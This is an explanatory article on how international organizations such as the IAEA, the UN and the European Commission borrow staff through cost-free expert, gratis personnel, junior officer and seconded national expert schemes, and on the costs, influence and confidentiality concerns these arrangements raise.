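# Seconded National Experts and Cost-Free Experts in International Organizations

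## What it means to lend staff to an international organization

International organizations hire most of their professional staff directly and pay them with money from their member states. They also borrow specialists from governments, research laboratories and other employers, usually for a year or several. The lender keeps paying the specialist's salary or refunds it to the organization. This is called secondment, the temporary loan of a worker who keeps a job with the lender or the right to return to one. The person on loan is the secondee, and the receiving organization is the host. By the mid-1990s, people on loan to the United Nations were planning peacekeeping operations, inspecting weapons sites in Iraq and working for two war-crimes tribunals, according to a press summary of a report by the Secretary-General (United Nations, 1997). A future international agency for artificial intelligence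 might use secondment to get engineers it could not hire itself.

### The ordinary international civil servant

Two articles in *Chapter XV* of the UN Charter, which covers the Secretariat (the UN's permanent staff), set the normal rules from which every loan of staff departs. Under Article 100, the Secretary-General and the staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government or other outside authority, and each member state undertakes not to try to influence them in their work. Under Article 101, the Secretary-General appoints the staff, and the "paramount consideration" is to secure the highest standards of efficiency, competence and integrity, with due regard to recruiting on as wide a geographical basis as possible.

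These officials' salaries come mainly from the regular budget, to which all member states must contribute according to an agreed scale, so no single state can stop an official's pay because it dislikes the official's work. International civil servants do not necessarily stay for life. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, typically starts its staff on three-year contracts and later rotates them out. According to the IAEA's *Professional staff* page, this is partly so that their home countries get them back with new expertise. While they serve, a single organization hires them, pays them and directs their work, whereas two bodies share those roles when staff are on loan.

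### The forms of loan

At the IAEA, a cost-free expert (CFE) is a specialist whose post a member state funds wholly or partly. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Cost-Free Experts*, a recruitment page for American candidates, describes a CFE as someone with a skill not readily available among the agency's professional staff, who generally works for two years on a defined task that the current budget cannot finance. Type A, the most common arrangement, gives the expert a fixed-term contract with nearly all the benefits and immunities of an IAEA official, and the US government's support programme reimburses the agency for the full cost. In type B, a member state or an organization within it pays the expert directly. In type C, the agency and the state share the arrangement.

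A seconded national expert (SNE) works in an institution of the European Union while still employed by a national administration or another approved body. The European Commission's *Rules on the secondment to the Commission of national experts* (2008) require the home employer to keep paying the expert's salary and to remain responsible for social security and pension throughout the secondment.

The UN uses the term "gratis personnel" for people whom governments or other bodies provide at no salary cost to it. Type I gratis personnel serve under established schemes, such as those for interns and associate experts (an earlier name for junior professional officers). The United Nations' administrative instruction *Gratis personnel* (1999) governs type II, who serve under none of these schemes. Under its model agreement, they are in no respect UN officials or staff but serve as "experts on mission",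 a separate legal status with its own privileges and immunities.

A junior professional officer (JPO) is an early-career staff member whose post a government funds, usually for about two years. Under the UN Development Programme's guidelines, *Junior Professional Officer Programme* (2025), these officers hold fixed-term UN appointments at the two lowest professional grades. The IAEA's *Junior Professional Officer Programme* describes a similar scheme, in which sponsoring governments select candidates under 32. Many JPOs have no job at home to return to, so they are secondees only in the loose sense that a government funds their post and often has a say in who fills it.

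| | Who pays? | Who holds the employment contract? | Who gives the orders? | Where does the person work afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary official | Member states together, mainly through the regular budget | The organization | The organization | In the organization, or elsewhere once the contract ends |
| Cost-free expert, type A | The IAEA, which the lender reimburses | The IAEA | An IAEA supervisor | Open, unless a former employer has kept a place |
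| Cost-free expert, type B | The lender, directly | Normally the lender | An IAEA supervisor | Normally with the lender |
| Seconded national expert | The home employer; the host may add allowances | The home employer | The host institution | Normally with the home employer |
| Gratis personnel, type II | The lender | The lender | A UN official | Normally with the lender; no UN Secretariat post for six months |
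| Junior professional officer | The sponsoring government | The UN organization | The UN organization | Often in the UN system |

Every scheme formally puts the secondee under the host's supervision, and the Commission, the UN and UNDP all expressly forbid their seconded staff to take instructions from a government. The other terms vary, even among people who are all called seconded. An American nuclear engineer on a type A contract is legally close to an ordinary IAEA official, except that the US government funds the salary. A French tax inspector on loan to the Commission is still a French civil servant.

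A single lender may use more than one legal form. *Detail and Transfer of Federal Employees to International Organizations*, in the online code of US federal regulations (eCFR), provides for two. An employee on "detail" remains with the home agency. An employee on "transfer" leaves the agency to join the international organization, but has a right to the old job or an equivalent one if he or she applies within 90 days of leaving the organization. Either arrangement can last up to five years, or eight if the Secretary of State finds an extension to be in the national interest. In both cases the home agency must consider the absent employee for every promotion as if he or she had stayed. This rule protects the employee's career, but it also means that the home agency continues to decide the promotions of someone who is supposed to answer only to the host.

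The contract matters most in disputes, discipline and dismissal. A JPO is a UN staff member, so he or she can take a dispute to the UN's internal tribunals, and the organization can discipline a JPO like any other staff member. The United Nations can end the service of gratis personnel for cause with a month's notice. To remove someone sooner, it has to report the breach to the lender and seek its agreement, although the Secretary-General may bar the person from the building in the meantime.

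### Why organizations borrow

Hosts most readily say that they borrow staff because the skills they need are scarce. The Commission's rules refer to areas where expertise "is not readily available", and the UN instruction uses almost the same words. Brookhaven National Laboratory, for example, lists posts for a data management engineer, a senior expert in measuring nuclear material without destroying it, and an AI engineer at a middle professional grade. An agency may badly need such a specialist but have too little work of that kind to justify a permanent post.

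Some needs are also temporary, or arise before there is a budget for them. When the Security Council or the General Assembly gives the UN a new task, months can pass before the Assembly approves a budget for it. The 1999 instruction lets the Secretary-General accept free staff to cover the gap. It also allows free staff for very specialized functions, for an initial period of up to a year. At each new budget, the department must then consider whether the UN should develop the expertise itself.

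Tight budgets are another reason organizations accept lent staff. The US Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024) reports that the IAEA tries to limit the growth of its regular budget and that its inspection work has had to rely on voluntary contributions. In 1996 the UN Secretary-General said that managers were seeking free staff to offset shrinking resources and that some activities could no longer run without them.

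Organizations also borrow staff when hiring is slow or fails. The United Nations (1998) reported a complaint to the General Assembly's budget committee in May 1998 that the UN's own failed recruitment should not be a reason to accept people on loan. But borrowing is not always quick. When the UN can foresee a need, it must first approach all member states and give them two months to name candidates.

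Organizations disagree about whether a lack of money is an acceptable reason to use free staff. In *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (1997), the UN General Assembly decided that the UN should not seek free staff for financial reasons. The IAEA, however, defines a cost-free expert partly as someone who does work that the budget cannot cover. The difference is partly in how openly organizations acknowledge a lack of money. A manager who has no funds for a post can usually also describe the skill as unavailable in-house, and an outsider will find it hard to tell which shortage came first.

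### Why lenders lend

Governments that lend staff get training for them in return. The IAEA's *Member States Support Programmes* page lists benefits to states that include developing their own competencies by placing cost-free experts and JPOs in the agency, visibly supporting nuclear verification, working directly with the agency's specialists and having no annual commitment. An official who comes home after two years knows how the host makes decisions and whom to call there. The Commission's rules describe a more modest benefit, the exchange of experience in European policies between national administrations and Brussels.

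Influence is a less official motive, and JPO programmes show most clearly how a government can gain it without issuing instructions. UNDP offices enter job descriptions in an online system, and governments choose which ones to pay for, often in line with their national development strategies. UNDP removes requests that have found no sponsor after two years. The sponsor therefore helps decide which work gets extra staff, even though the officer, once in post, must take orders only from UNDP.

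Some governments want the staff they lend to stay at the organization. Norec, the agency that runs Norway's Junior Professional Officer (JPO) programme, commissioned *Norwegian Junior Professional Officers in the UN* from Fafo, a research institute in Oslo, to learn how the programme could help Norwegians stay in the UN system. Over the past 20 years more than 57 per cent of UNDP's JPOs have gone on to work there. A government that pays for two years may therefore have one of its nationals in the institution for decades, although that person will by then be an ordinary official on the UN's payroll.

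### What a cost-free expert costs

The name "cost-free expert" is misleading in two ways. First, somebody still pays for the expert. Brookhaven National Laboratory warns that the experts are "cost-free" only to the IAEA. For a Junior Professional Officer (JPO), the sponsor pays an average of $320,000 to $450,000 for two years, according to *UN JPO Programme* (2024), a fact sheet from UN DESA, which runs the scheme for the UN Secretariat.

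The second is that the host pays as well. In 1996 the Secretary-General worked out the cost of 124 military officers on loan to the UN's peacekeeping department. Their governments paid them about $12.5 million a year. The UN spent about $17,900 a year on each officer for support such as secretarial help, office space, communications and medical services, or 18 per cent of what the governments paid. Duty travel raised the share to about 20 per cent, and one-time spending on furniture, computers and alterations to the premises raised it to 33 per cent.

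The UN asked lenders to pay 13 per cent of salary towards these expenses. On an average salary of about $101,000, that yields about $13,100 per officer, $4,800 less than the yearly support cost. Some governments refused to pay even that, arguing that the UN was already getting a bargain. In the United Nations' *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (1998), the Secretary-General explained that without the charge, the support costs would fall on the assessed budgets, so all member states, including poor ones, would subsidize the loans of a few. He nevertheless concluded that the charge made little sense under the new and much narrower conditions for accepting free staff. Under the model agreement of 1999, the UN supplies the office, equipment and support staff.

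In the EU the host may also pay the secondee a living allowance. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, set the daily rate at €180.65 from January 2026 (*Adjustment of subsistence allowances for SNEs*). The Commission's rules make the allowance payable seven days a week, so a full year comes to almost €66,000, before a monthly supplement of up to €1,019 for those who come from far away. The home employer pays the salary of every seconded national expert, so "cost-free" has a different meaning in Brussels, where it describes an expert who receives no allowances from the Commission either. The European Commission (2026) advertises both kinds in its vacancy lists.

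Budgets do not show the time that permanent staff spend supervising seconded experts, or what the host loses when they leave. A cost-free expert leaves behind quarterly reports and a final one, and the Commission owns whatever its seconded experts produce. But experts who build a system take with them the knowledge of why it works as it does and what they tried first. The host loses an expert whom the lender values on return, and at the UN the six-month bar on Secretariat posts prevents a department from hiring its best secondee immediately. The IAEA also loses some of its ordinary staff through rotation, but a two-year loan gives less time to pass knowledge on.

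Two objections to borrowed staff recur. The chairman of the UN's advisory committee on budgets raised both in 1997 when he warned that the practice could "distort the international character of the Organization and the equality of Member States". The first is divided loyalty, since someone whose salary, promotion and next job depend on a government has reason to keep that government content, whatever the host's rules require. The second is dominance by the states that can afford to lend staff. In 1996, developed countries supplied 80 per cent of the UN's gratis personnel.

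## Cost-free experts at the IAEA

Safeguards are the IAEA's checks on civilian nuclear material. Inspectors count containers of uranium or plutonium, measure their contents and compare the results with the plant's records. Cameras and tamper-revealing seals are used to monitor the material between visits, and laboratories test samples from walls and equipment for traces of undeclared nuclear work. GAO reports that the agency applied safeguards at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations in 188 countries in 2022.

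This work needs new instruments and methods, but the IAEA does little research itself. Its member states regarded it as an organization that applies techniques, and they wanted to keep research and development for themselves. The agency acknowledged that it needed better equipment. In 1977 the United States founded the first member state support programme (MSSP), a standing arrangement through which a state voluntarily supports safeguards. Congress authorized $5 million over five years, according to the International Safeguards Project Office's 2008 web page *The U.S. Support Program to IAEA Safeguards*. By 2002 the programme had $11.2 million a year, and GAO puts the 2022 figure at $18.1 million in cash and in kind, not adjusted for inflation.

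Leaving research to the states also affected staffing. Many of the people who know the newest techniques work in national laboratories, so the agency has to borrow them or wait for what they produce, which can take years. In 2007 the IAEA proposed a system that would check uranium cylinders with no inspector present. Two American laboratories worked out the methods with US funding, the agency formally requested a prototype in 2013, and the prototype arrived in February 2022. The agency also needs people in Vienna to specify such equipment, test it and fit it into agency procedures, so support programmes supply experts as well as machines.

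### From a request to a job in Vienna

A cost-free post begins with a need that the Department of Safeguards has put in writing. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists 17 capabilities for which the department most needs outside support, including artificial intelligence tools for analysing data and ways to safeguard small reactors and reactors on ships. Section heads and directors set the priorities by considering, among other things, how urgent each capability is and whether its benefits justify the effort. A companion programme, updated every two years, turns these priorities into work plans. The *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023* contained 26 work plans, on subjects from satellite images to inspector training.

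A staff member then writes a proposal for a "task", which may call for a device, a training course, laboratory work or an expert. After the department approves it, a coordination team sends it to one or more support programmes. IAEA officials choose which programmes to ask based on what they know of each state's interests, priorities and resources. They can name a preferred programme and, in the American case, even a preferred laboratory. Donors' preferences thus affect the requests even before donors respond.

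In the United States, the request goes to the Subgroup on Safeguards Technical Support. The Department of Energy chairs this committee, which also includes the Departments of State and Defense and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The committee decides whether to accept and fund the task. The International Safeguards Project Office at Brookhaven National Laboratory helps evaluate requests and monitors the work.

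When a task requires an expert, Brookhaven National Laboratory advertises the post. Under a type A arrangement, the IAEA formally makes the appointment, but it can fill the post this way only if the US government agrees to fund it.

Alexis Trahan came to Vienna by this route after leading projects in international safeguards and safeguards research at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. In the International Safeguards Project Office's *Meet the People of IAEA Safeguards*, she says that her work in the section for safeguards concepts and approaches includes helping designers of advanced reactors consider safeguards early and dealing with a shipping industry that is considering nuclear technology. Both subjects are on the department's list of 17. She used to work mainly on individual radiation detectors, and now looks at how policy and technical measures combine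 across a whole state.

She advises applicants to talk first to people they already know at the IAEA, which is easier for someone from a laboratory that has already sent people there. Her subject also matters to the lender. The US government spent $3.2 million in fiscal year 2022 on a programme that teaches safeguards to American reactor developers, who hope to export. A company that leaves room for the agency's cameras in its original design may avoid an expensive refit. The lender and the host want much the same thing here, so such requests are presumably the easiest to get approved.

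An IAEA task officer runs each task, holds an opening meeting, and settles the work plan in consultation with a contact from the support programme. Both sides then write status reports and meet to review progress. The expert takes orders only from the agency, but the lender regularly learns how the task is going and has some say in its direction. This all happens openly, under the agency's procedures.

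When the work is done, the task officer reports on what it achieved, what the department learned and how it is using the results. The post may then end or continue. According to GAO, posts last from one to seven years, depending on the arrangement.

If the need turns out to be permanent, the IAEA seldom has room to move the post into its regular budget. Since the 1980s it has followed a policy of "zero real growth", under which the regular budget generally rises only with inflation, so a new permanent post must usually displace something else.

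Voluntary contributions can also keep people at the IAEA when its ordinary rules would require them to leave. Most professional staff must leave after seven years. Trevor Findlay (2012), in *Unleashing the Nuclear Watchdog*, notes that some then stay on short contracts that their home states pay for. In 2005, GAO reported that the IAEA would not hire a specialist with unique skills in analysing environmental samples because he was over its retirement age, so the United States engaged him as a part-time consultant to the agency.

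### Analysts, trainers and inspectors

The department uses voluntary cash contributions to pay temporary staff who are not inspectors. In 2022 the experts and junior officers it paid this way evaluated data, worked on safeguards training and analyzed the nuclear fuel cycle (the steps from uranium ore to spent fuel), among other things. Only the regular budget pays for inspections and inspectors' salaries. IAEA officials told GAO that the agency has this rule because it cannot rely on voluntary contributions, which are not guaranteed, for its core functions.

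The rule also helps the agency appear impartial, because a state under suspicion cannot complain that a rival government is paying the inspectors. The UN did not have this protection in Iraq, where governments lent it the inspectors.

But the rule limits the number of inspectors, because only the regular budget can pay them and that budget hardly grows. Findlay wrote in the Belfer Center's *What Price Nuclear Governance* (2016) that the inspectorate had stayed at about 250 people for several years, while the amount of material and the number of facilities under safeguards had increased substantially. Over the same period, the number of analysts, whose salaries donors are allowed to pay, grew. New cameras and remote monitoring explain part of the shift toward analysts.

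Analysts can affect what the agency concludes about a country without entering a plant. Their work on samples, satellite images and technical publications helps determine which questions inspectors ask. Donors also work directly with inspectors. Germany's support programme, for example, trains them to inspect enrichment plants. The ban on voluntary funding for inspectors therefore protects visits and measurements, but donors can still fund much of the analysis before and after a visit.

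### How many experts, and who pays

In 2022, voluntary cash contributions paid for 35 cost-free experts and 24 junior professional officers in the IAEA's safeguards programme. The programme received $160.6 million from the regular budget and $27.4 million in voluntary cash, about 15 per cent of the total. The number of cost-free experts may have been higher, because GAO counted those whose salaries came from cash contributions and may have omitted those whom governments paid directly.

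UN DESA prices a junior professional officer at $320,000 to $450,000 for two years. If an IAEA post costs about the same as a UN one, 35 experts at that rate would cost $5.6 million to $7.9 million a year. Cost-free experts are usually more senior, however. If each costs 50 per cent more, the total rises to between $8.4 million and $11.8 million, or roughly 30 to 45 per cent of the voluntary cash. The 24 junior officers would add $3.8 million to $5.4 million. The actual sum depends on grades and family allowances, so these figures indicate only the scale.

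Even so, the estimate helps explain why the agency does not hire these people itself. Paying for the 35 experts from the regular budget would have required 5 to 7 per cent more safeguards funding. Member states rarely make exceptions to zero real growth, and when they did in 2003, they approved a real increase of 10 per cent in the regular budget, spread over several years.

The help also comes mainly from a few programmes. In 2022 the department had 410 active tasks with 22 support programmes. Five programmes had accepted 223 of the tasks, or 54 per cent: the United States 105, the European Commission 35, France 29, the United Kingdom 28 and Japan 26. Russia had 12 and China 3. Together with Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, they had 37, or 9 per cent. More than 150 member states had no programme.

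A country with a quarter of the tasks does not necessarily supply a quarter of the experts, because one task may bring a person to Vienna for several years while another may fund software or laboratory tests. Each donor's share of the cash is probably a better guide to who supports these posts, since cash pays the salaries. Cash contributions are much more concentrated among donors than tasks are.

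| In 2022 | United States | Total | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular budget, whole agency | $105.0 million | $417.9 million | 25% |
| Support tasks for safeguards | 105 | 410 | 26% |
| Voluntary cash for safeguards | $17.6 million | $27.4 million | about 64% |

The last share is approximate because GAO took the American amount from US government records and the total from the IAEA's annual report. Some of the American cash also paid for things other than experts, such as safeguards in Ukraine. Even so, the United States provided a far larger share of the money that can pay for experts than of the dues that all members owe.

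Findlay observes that the IAEA's budget calculations leave out cost-free experts and in-kind contributions. The Director General's report *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat*, which breaks staff down by grade and nationality, covers regular staff appointed with money from the regular budget. That definition excludes experts whose salaries a donor refunds, so a member state worried about the geographical distribution of staff could not learn from the report who supplies these experts.

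### Dependence on donors

Findlay objects mainly to how voluntary money affects management. In 2012 he wrote that the free consultants member states provide to fill gaps "distort proper personnel management". A manager who can get a free specialist has less reason to plan for a successor, train existing staff or argue for a permanent post.

Four years later Findlay asked whether voluntary contributions had become "a Faustian bargain". Donors often earmark money for a particular activity, which distorts the agency's declared priorities, and uncertainty about future contributions makes planning difficult. Permanent staff also have to raise and administer these funds, because no one provides extra money for that work. Findlay also quotes researchers at an American national laboratory who had called the agency "a de facto charity".

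Findlay's complaint about contracts applies less well to American cost-free experts. He says that the agency may offer only one-year contracts when it uses voluntary money, and that many leading specialists will not leave a secure job at home for a year. The US programme's posts last for two years or more, and some cost-free experts can stay for up to seven. Secondment also reduces the risk, since an expert who can return to a laboratory has less to lose than someone who has resigned to come to Vienna.

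The IAEA's work on nuclear security helps states protect nuclear material from theft and sabotage. In 2003, according to GAO, donors earmarked more than 94 per cent of their contributions to the Nuclear Security Fund for specific activities. NTI (2019), an American non-profit organization that works on nuclear risks, found that staff numbers varied considerably with how many people were on short contracts or on loan as cost-free experts.

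IAEA leaders have made some of the same criticisms. Introducing the budget for 2014–2015, the Director General described voluntary contributions as "unpredictable, often tied to restrictive conditions" and as a risk to programmes. The agency's defence is that it decides what it needs first. It publishes its priorities, links each request to them, and then asks donors to choose among the requests. This helps prevent governments from inventing posts for their own nationals, but donors can still leave unpopular needs unmet. The department's unfunded verification work rose by about half, from €45.7 million in 2018–2019 to €69.1 million in 2022–2023.

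The UN's Joint Inspection Unit (2012), which reviews management across the UN system, urged the IAEA's Director General to raise more voluntary money through an agency-wide fundraising strategy, because member states were asking the agency for more while its regular budget barely changed. In 2007 the same unit had called the reliance of UN bodies on voluntary contributions for core functions a "major cause for concern". That concern is reasonable, but if member states will not raise the regular budget, refusing voluntary money would only leave more of the work undone.

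The largest donors can also point out that they pay for a benefit all states share. In 2013 the United States contributed about €57.9 million to safeguards, €22.2 million of it voluntarily, and the agency spent almost nothing on inspecting American facilities. Carlson and Tilemann (2026), in *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, give a less flattering account of donors' motives. They write that some governments pressed for smaller regular budgets whatever the real costs, then made voluntary payments for the programmes they considered vital. This lets a government hold down everyone's compulsory dues and still choose which programmes receive its extra money.

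### Western influence and confidential information

Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy coordination at the IAEA, is concerned more with politics than with management. In *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, an interview with Gevorgyan (2026), he discusses the "state-level approach", in which the agency considers a country's nuclear activities as a whole and how it might obtain a weapon, instead of looking mainly at individual declared facilities. Rauf says much of the momentum behind the approach came from the United States, where nuclear weapons laboratories funded related work. The approach then became entangled in the rivalry between Washington and Moscow. He also says the agency's reliance on American money inevitably influences how it works.

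He does not mention cost-free experts. His argument applies to them only indirectly, because some come from the same laboratories and work on the same concepts. If American expertise shapes the agency's thinking, cost-free experts are one channel for it, but probably not the largest. In fiscal year 2022 the US nuclear security administration allotted about $35.8 million to safeguards research in the United States, more than all donors together gave the IAEA's safeguards programme in cash. Even if every American expert left the agency, the laboratories could still develop a method on their own initiative and demonstrate it to the agency, which might then request it.

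Experts can have this kind of influence without being disloyal. An expert from Los Alamos can follow every instruction from an IAEA supervisor and still bring the laboratory's assumptions to the work, including ideas about which signs of a weapons programme matter most. The best protection is probably colleagues with different training who can challenge those assumptions, but that variety is hard to achieve when so much of the money comes from one country.

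Rauf himself describes some limits on outside influence. The Secretariat develops its methods in consultation with member states, which can review and comment on proposed improvements. When states negotiated the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, they refused the agency some of the powers it wanted. He also believes that under Rafael Grossi, the current Director General, the agency is once again seen as technically independent. The United States still pays about a quarter of the regular budget and gives large voluntary sums, so dependence on American money has not prevented the agency from regaining that reputation.

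Cost-free experts' access to confidential information raises a different problem. States give the agency details of their nuclear plants and stocks on the understanding that it will protect them. Experts who evaluate data may see some of these details, and so may engineers who build the systems that hold them. The department is now creating a single platform to bring together data from many sources, and Brookhaven's vacancies have included data and AI engineers. If people in such posts later return to a government laboratory, they will still know any confidential information they saw.

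Findlay objects to the effects of cost-free experts on management, while Rauf worries about the information coming into the agency. Neither bases his case on a leak by a cost-free expert. Rauf says some states give the agency intelligence that it cannot independently verify and insist that it keep their identity secret from the country they accuse. Ordinary officials also go home with what they have learned, and in 2012 only about 34 per cent of the professional staff had long-term contracts. Cost-free experts differ mainly in that the government paying for the post may also be their next employer and may know exactly which task they worked on.

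The agency can also lose rare skills through this turnover. Findlay describes an experienced American technician at the agency's laboratory in Seibersdorf, near Vienna, who had to leave under the normal rotation rules although his skills were irreplaceable and the US government protested. He considers such cases rare and thinks rotation, on balance, serves the agency well, partly because it brings in new ideas. Cost-free experts also bring new ideas, but their departure does more harm when the post ends with it, because the agency then has no successor to train.

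### Funding in 2026

By January 2026 there were 24 support programmes. Switzerland had founded one in 2021, and the United Arab Emirates and Norway had each founded one in 2023. These three were the first new programmes since 2013. The United States was still on the IAEA's list, as were Russia and China, but the list gives no amounts, so it does not show whether American support had risen or fallen since 2022.

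The department considers improvements to its capabilities "evermore dependent" on voluntary contributions and help in kind. It is asking donors to commit to sustained funding for particular areas, such as training and laboratories. The IAEA attracts support programmes by leaving them free of annual commitments, and sustained funding would limit that freedom. Governments like being able to stop paying whenever they choose, but this troubles the agency.

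The department is also looking for new kinds of donor. Between 2021 and GAO's review in 2024, it signed agreements with seven "non-traditional" partners, a group that may include companies, universities, foundations and civil society organizations. It is exploring a fund through which companies could support innovation with money, services or equipment, which would make it less dependent on a few governments. If the companies built reactors or sold safeguards equipment, though, the agency would have to show that their gifts did not affect its judgement of their products.

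A more immediate danger in 2026 was that member states would not pay what they already owed. In June Grossi warned that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless significant payments arrived soon. Carlson and Tilemann report that the United States and China, which together account for 45 per cent of the agency's annual budget, had increasingly failed to pay on time. They call the delays bullying behaviour. The United States had for decades paid its dues at least eight months after they fell due on 1 January. A large contributor can cause trouble long before it loses its vote, which happens only when it is more than two years in arrears.

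Regular money carries risk too, because a large contributor can put pressure on the agency by paying its dues late. Late dues threaten even the inspectors, whereas a loss of voluntary money would mainly affect other work. If the United States had withdrawn its voluntary cash in 2022, the safeguards programme would have lost nearly two-thirds of the money that can pay for cost-free experts and much of its development work, but inspectors' salaries would have been safe.

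## The European Commission's rules for seconded national experts

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces many of them, borrows far more people than the IAEA. It had 1,125 seconded national experts in October 2025, according to *Presencia española en las instituciones UE* (2026). This statistical bulletin is by the Unidad de Presencia de Españoles en las Instituciones UE, the Spanish government unit that tracks how many Spaniards work for the EU. The Commission also publishes its terms in unusual detail, including how many days' leave experts may take to visit their employer.

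The terms are in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 12.11.2008 laying down rules on the secondment* (2008), which officials cite by its number, C(2008) 6866. The decision took effect in January 2009, and the Commission amended it in 2010. It still applied in 2026. The European Commission's *Vacancy notice for a post of seconded national expert* (2026), dated 11 February, cites C(2008) 6866 as the rules governing the secondment, and Cedefop used Article 17 of the decision to set that year's allowances. Only the French text is authentic, so the English versions are only guides.

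Other EU bodies have their own rules. *Council Decision (EU) 2015/1027* (Council of the European Union, 2015) covers experts in the Council's secretariat. The European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO) cites the Commission's decision in its own rules and repeats part of that decision's preamble almost word for word. SESAR 3 JU (2026), a partnership that modernizes European air traffic management, asks for at least three years of university education. The Commission asks for three years of relevant work experience and two EU languages.

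### Who may lend an expert

An expert must have worked for their employer for at least 12 months before the secondment. The employer is normally a national, regional or local administration, or an intergovernmental organization. Ministries, courts, central banks and the staff of parliaments count as public administration.

The 12-month rule makes it harder for an outside interest to put someone on a ministry's payroll just to get that person to Brussels. But it covers only the previous year, so someone who left a chemical company for a ministry 13 months ago is eligible.

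The Commission's head of personnel may accept other lenders case by case, if the Commission needs a particular skill for a limited time. An independent university or research organization qualifies if it does not seek profits to distribute. So does a body that "is in fact part of the public sector", which must pass three tests:

- It is attached to a public administration, and a law or regulation created it.
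- Most of its money comes from public funds.
- Less than half of its activity competes with others on a market.

Spain's figures give an idea of who qualifies under rules of this kind. At the end of 2025, it had 205 experts on loan across all EU bodies, including 174 from central government, seven from the Bank of Spain, six from universities and one from the state lottery company.

The three tests cover a body's origin, income and business, but not who sits on its board or whose advice it follows. In 2013, two campaigners from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, asked the Commission to end the secondment of a French expert in DG SANCO, then its department for health and consumers. In *Open letter on the conflicts of interest with the seed industry*, Mammana and Pigeon (2013) alleged that the expert had ties to that industry, and wrote that France had "largely given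 away the direction of its seed policy to industry". If they were right about France, requiring a public employer gives weak protection, because an industry's views can reach the Commission through a public body.

The decision also contains a larger exception, which lets the commissioner responsible for personnel "exceptionally" admit an expert whose employer fails one or more of the tests, if the interest of the service justifies it. The wording does not exclude companies. The commissioner must report regularly on the use of this power, but only to the Commission, so outsiders may never learn how often it is used to admit experts from companies. The February notice mentions only public bodies, universities and research institutes as possible exceptions.

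### Company employees before 2009

Companies used to lend staff to the Commission more freely. In March 2008 it became known that 33 lobbyists, many of them from industry, were working there as seconded national experts while private firms paid their salaries. In *Conflicts of Interests in the EU*, Hoedeman (2008) used the case to argue for stricter rules on "revolving doors", the movement of people between public institutions and the interests they regulate. He was presenting the position of ALTER-EU, a coalition of more than 160 civil society groups, trade unions, academics and public affairs firms. He wrote that the Commission had long claimed to have the problem under control. "Lobbyist" was the critics' word, and the Commission would presumably have said "specialist", but the critics' main objection was that private firms were paying people who worked inside a public authority.

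A complaint from the same period to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, concerned a Greek lawyer who worked in the private sector in Athens. The lawyer applied for several of these posts in May 2007 and had three interviews, so a private-sector background evidently did not prevent a candidate from being interviewed.

The Commission adopted the current decision in November 2008. According to its preamble, the rule on public employers is meant to keep private interests from compromising the Commission's independence. The timing suggests that the critics had some effect, although the preamble does not mention them. From January 2009 the new rules, apart from those on allowances and travel, also applied to experts already in post.

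The restriction covers only the expert's current employer, but some complaints in those years were about past links to industry. In May 2006 the Commission denied a claim by Greenpeace that three Commission civil servants had previously had direct links with the chemical industry. Agence Europe (2006) reports that the three were working on REACH, the EU's law on chemicals, and that Greenpeace stood by its claim. A rule about which employers may lend experts would not have affected these civil servants, even if the claim was true.

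The restriction also has a drawback, because it rules out most borrowing from companies, where some skills are mainly found, and the Commission has trouble hiring some of those skills directly. In a review of recruitment by EU institutions, the European Court of Auditors (2024) estimated that a proper selection generally needs 9 to 12 candidates for each post. Some very specialized IT profiles drew only four to six applicants for each place on the list of successful candidates, even though the institutions were offering higher grades.

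### Selection through national governments

The European Commission sends its vacancies to each country's permanent representation, in effect the country's embassy to the EU, and asks it to forward the vacancies to the relevant ministries (European Commission, 2026). Candidates must also apply through the representation, and the Commission ignores applications sent directly by a candidate or an employer. It settles each secondment in an exchange of letters with the representation.

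This makes it hard for a department to strike a private deal with a friendly employer, and it ensures that the lender has agreed. It also lets a government decide which candidates the Commission sees, so a ministry can hold back someone it considers too independent or too useful to lose. The decision requires an "open and transparent" selection but leaves the details to the Commission's personnel department, and the February notice refers candidates to the instructions of their own administration.

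An initial secondment lasts from six months to two years, and renewals can bring the total to four years. The head of personnel may add up to two more years if the department asks and the interest of the service warrants it. After a full secondment, the expert must wait six years before another. An expert who served less than four years may return sooner to serve the remainder.

These limits keep the Commission from turning a secondment into a permanent job without a competition. They apply to the expert rather than the post, so when one expert leaves, the department can ask for another. Nothing in the decision prevents the same ministry from supplying the successor.

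### Allowances and cost-free posts

The living allowances that the Commission pays most experts follow the pay of EU officials, and the daily rate for Brussels has risen by 51 per cent since the decision took effect. An expert who receives the highest supplement for distance costs the Commission about €78,000 a year in allowances. The Commission deducts any similar allowance from another source, but may waive the deduction if the employer asks, which would let a government top up an expert's income in Brussels.

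A secondment is likely to cost the Commission less than hiring a temporary official, whose whole salary it would have to pay, but it may not cost taxpayers less. If a ministry spends €70,000 a year on an expert's salary and social insurance, the ministry and the Commission together would spend €136,000 to €148,000, before travel and office costs. The public would save money only if a temporary official cost more than that. A temporary official can also do more, such as leading a delegation, but only a secondment trains an employee for the ministry.

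The Commission pays only a cost-free expert's work expenses, such as official trips. In February 2026 it advertised a two-year cost-free post in the unit that tries to improve businesses' access to finance, for someone with at least five years' experience in a field such as banking regulation. The expert would help to estimate how much finance European firms lack and to design publicly supported ways of providing it. A government that wants to place someone in the unit must help with their living costs in Brussels or find someone who can live there on their salary from home.

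Under the decision, a cost-free expert must be covered by an agreement or exchange programme with the Commission, or the head of personnel must approve the case individually after considering, among other things, the expert's place of origin and geographical balance. The Commission also counts cost-free experts when it allocates staff each year, which makes it harder for a department to build up a hidden workforce paid for by others.

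Twenty-six of Spain's 205 experts, about 13 per cent, were cost-free. The share was about 10 per cent at the Commission (9 of 94) and 35 per cent at the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service (13 of 37). Eleven of the 26 were career diplomats. Two came from Spain's intelligence agency and worked in the Commission's department for migration and home affairs. These figures cover only Spain, and a richer government might well pay for more such posts.

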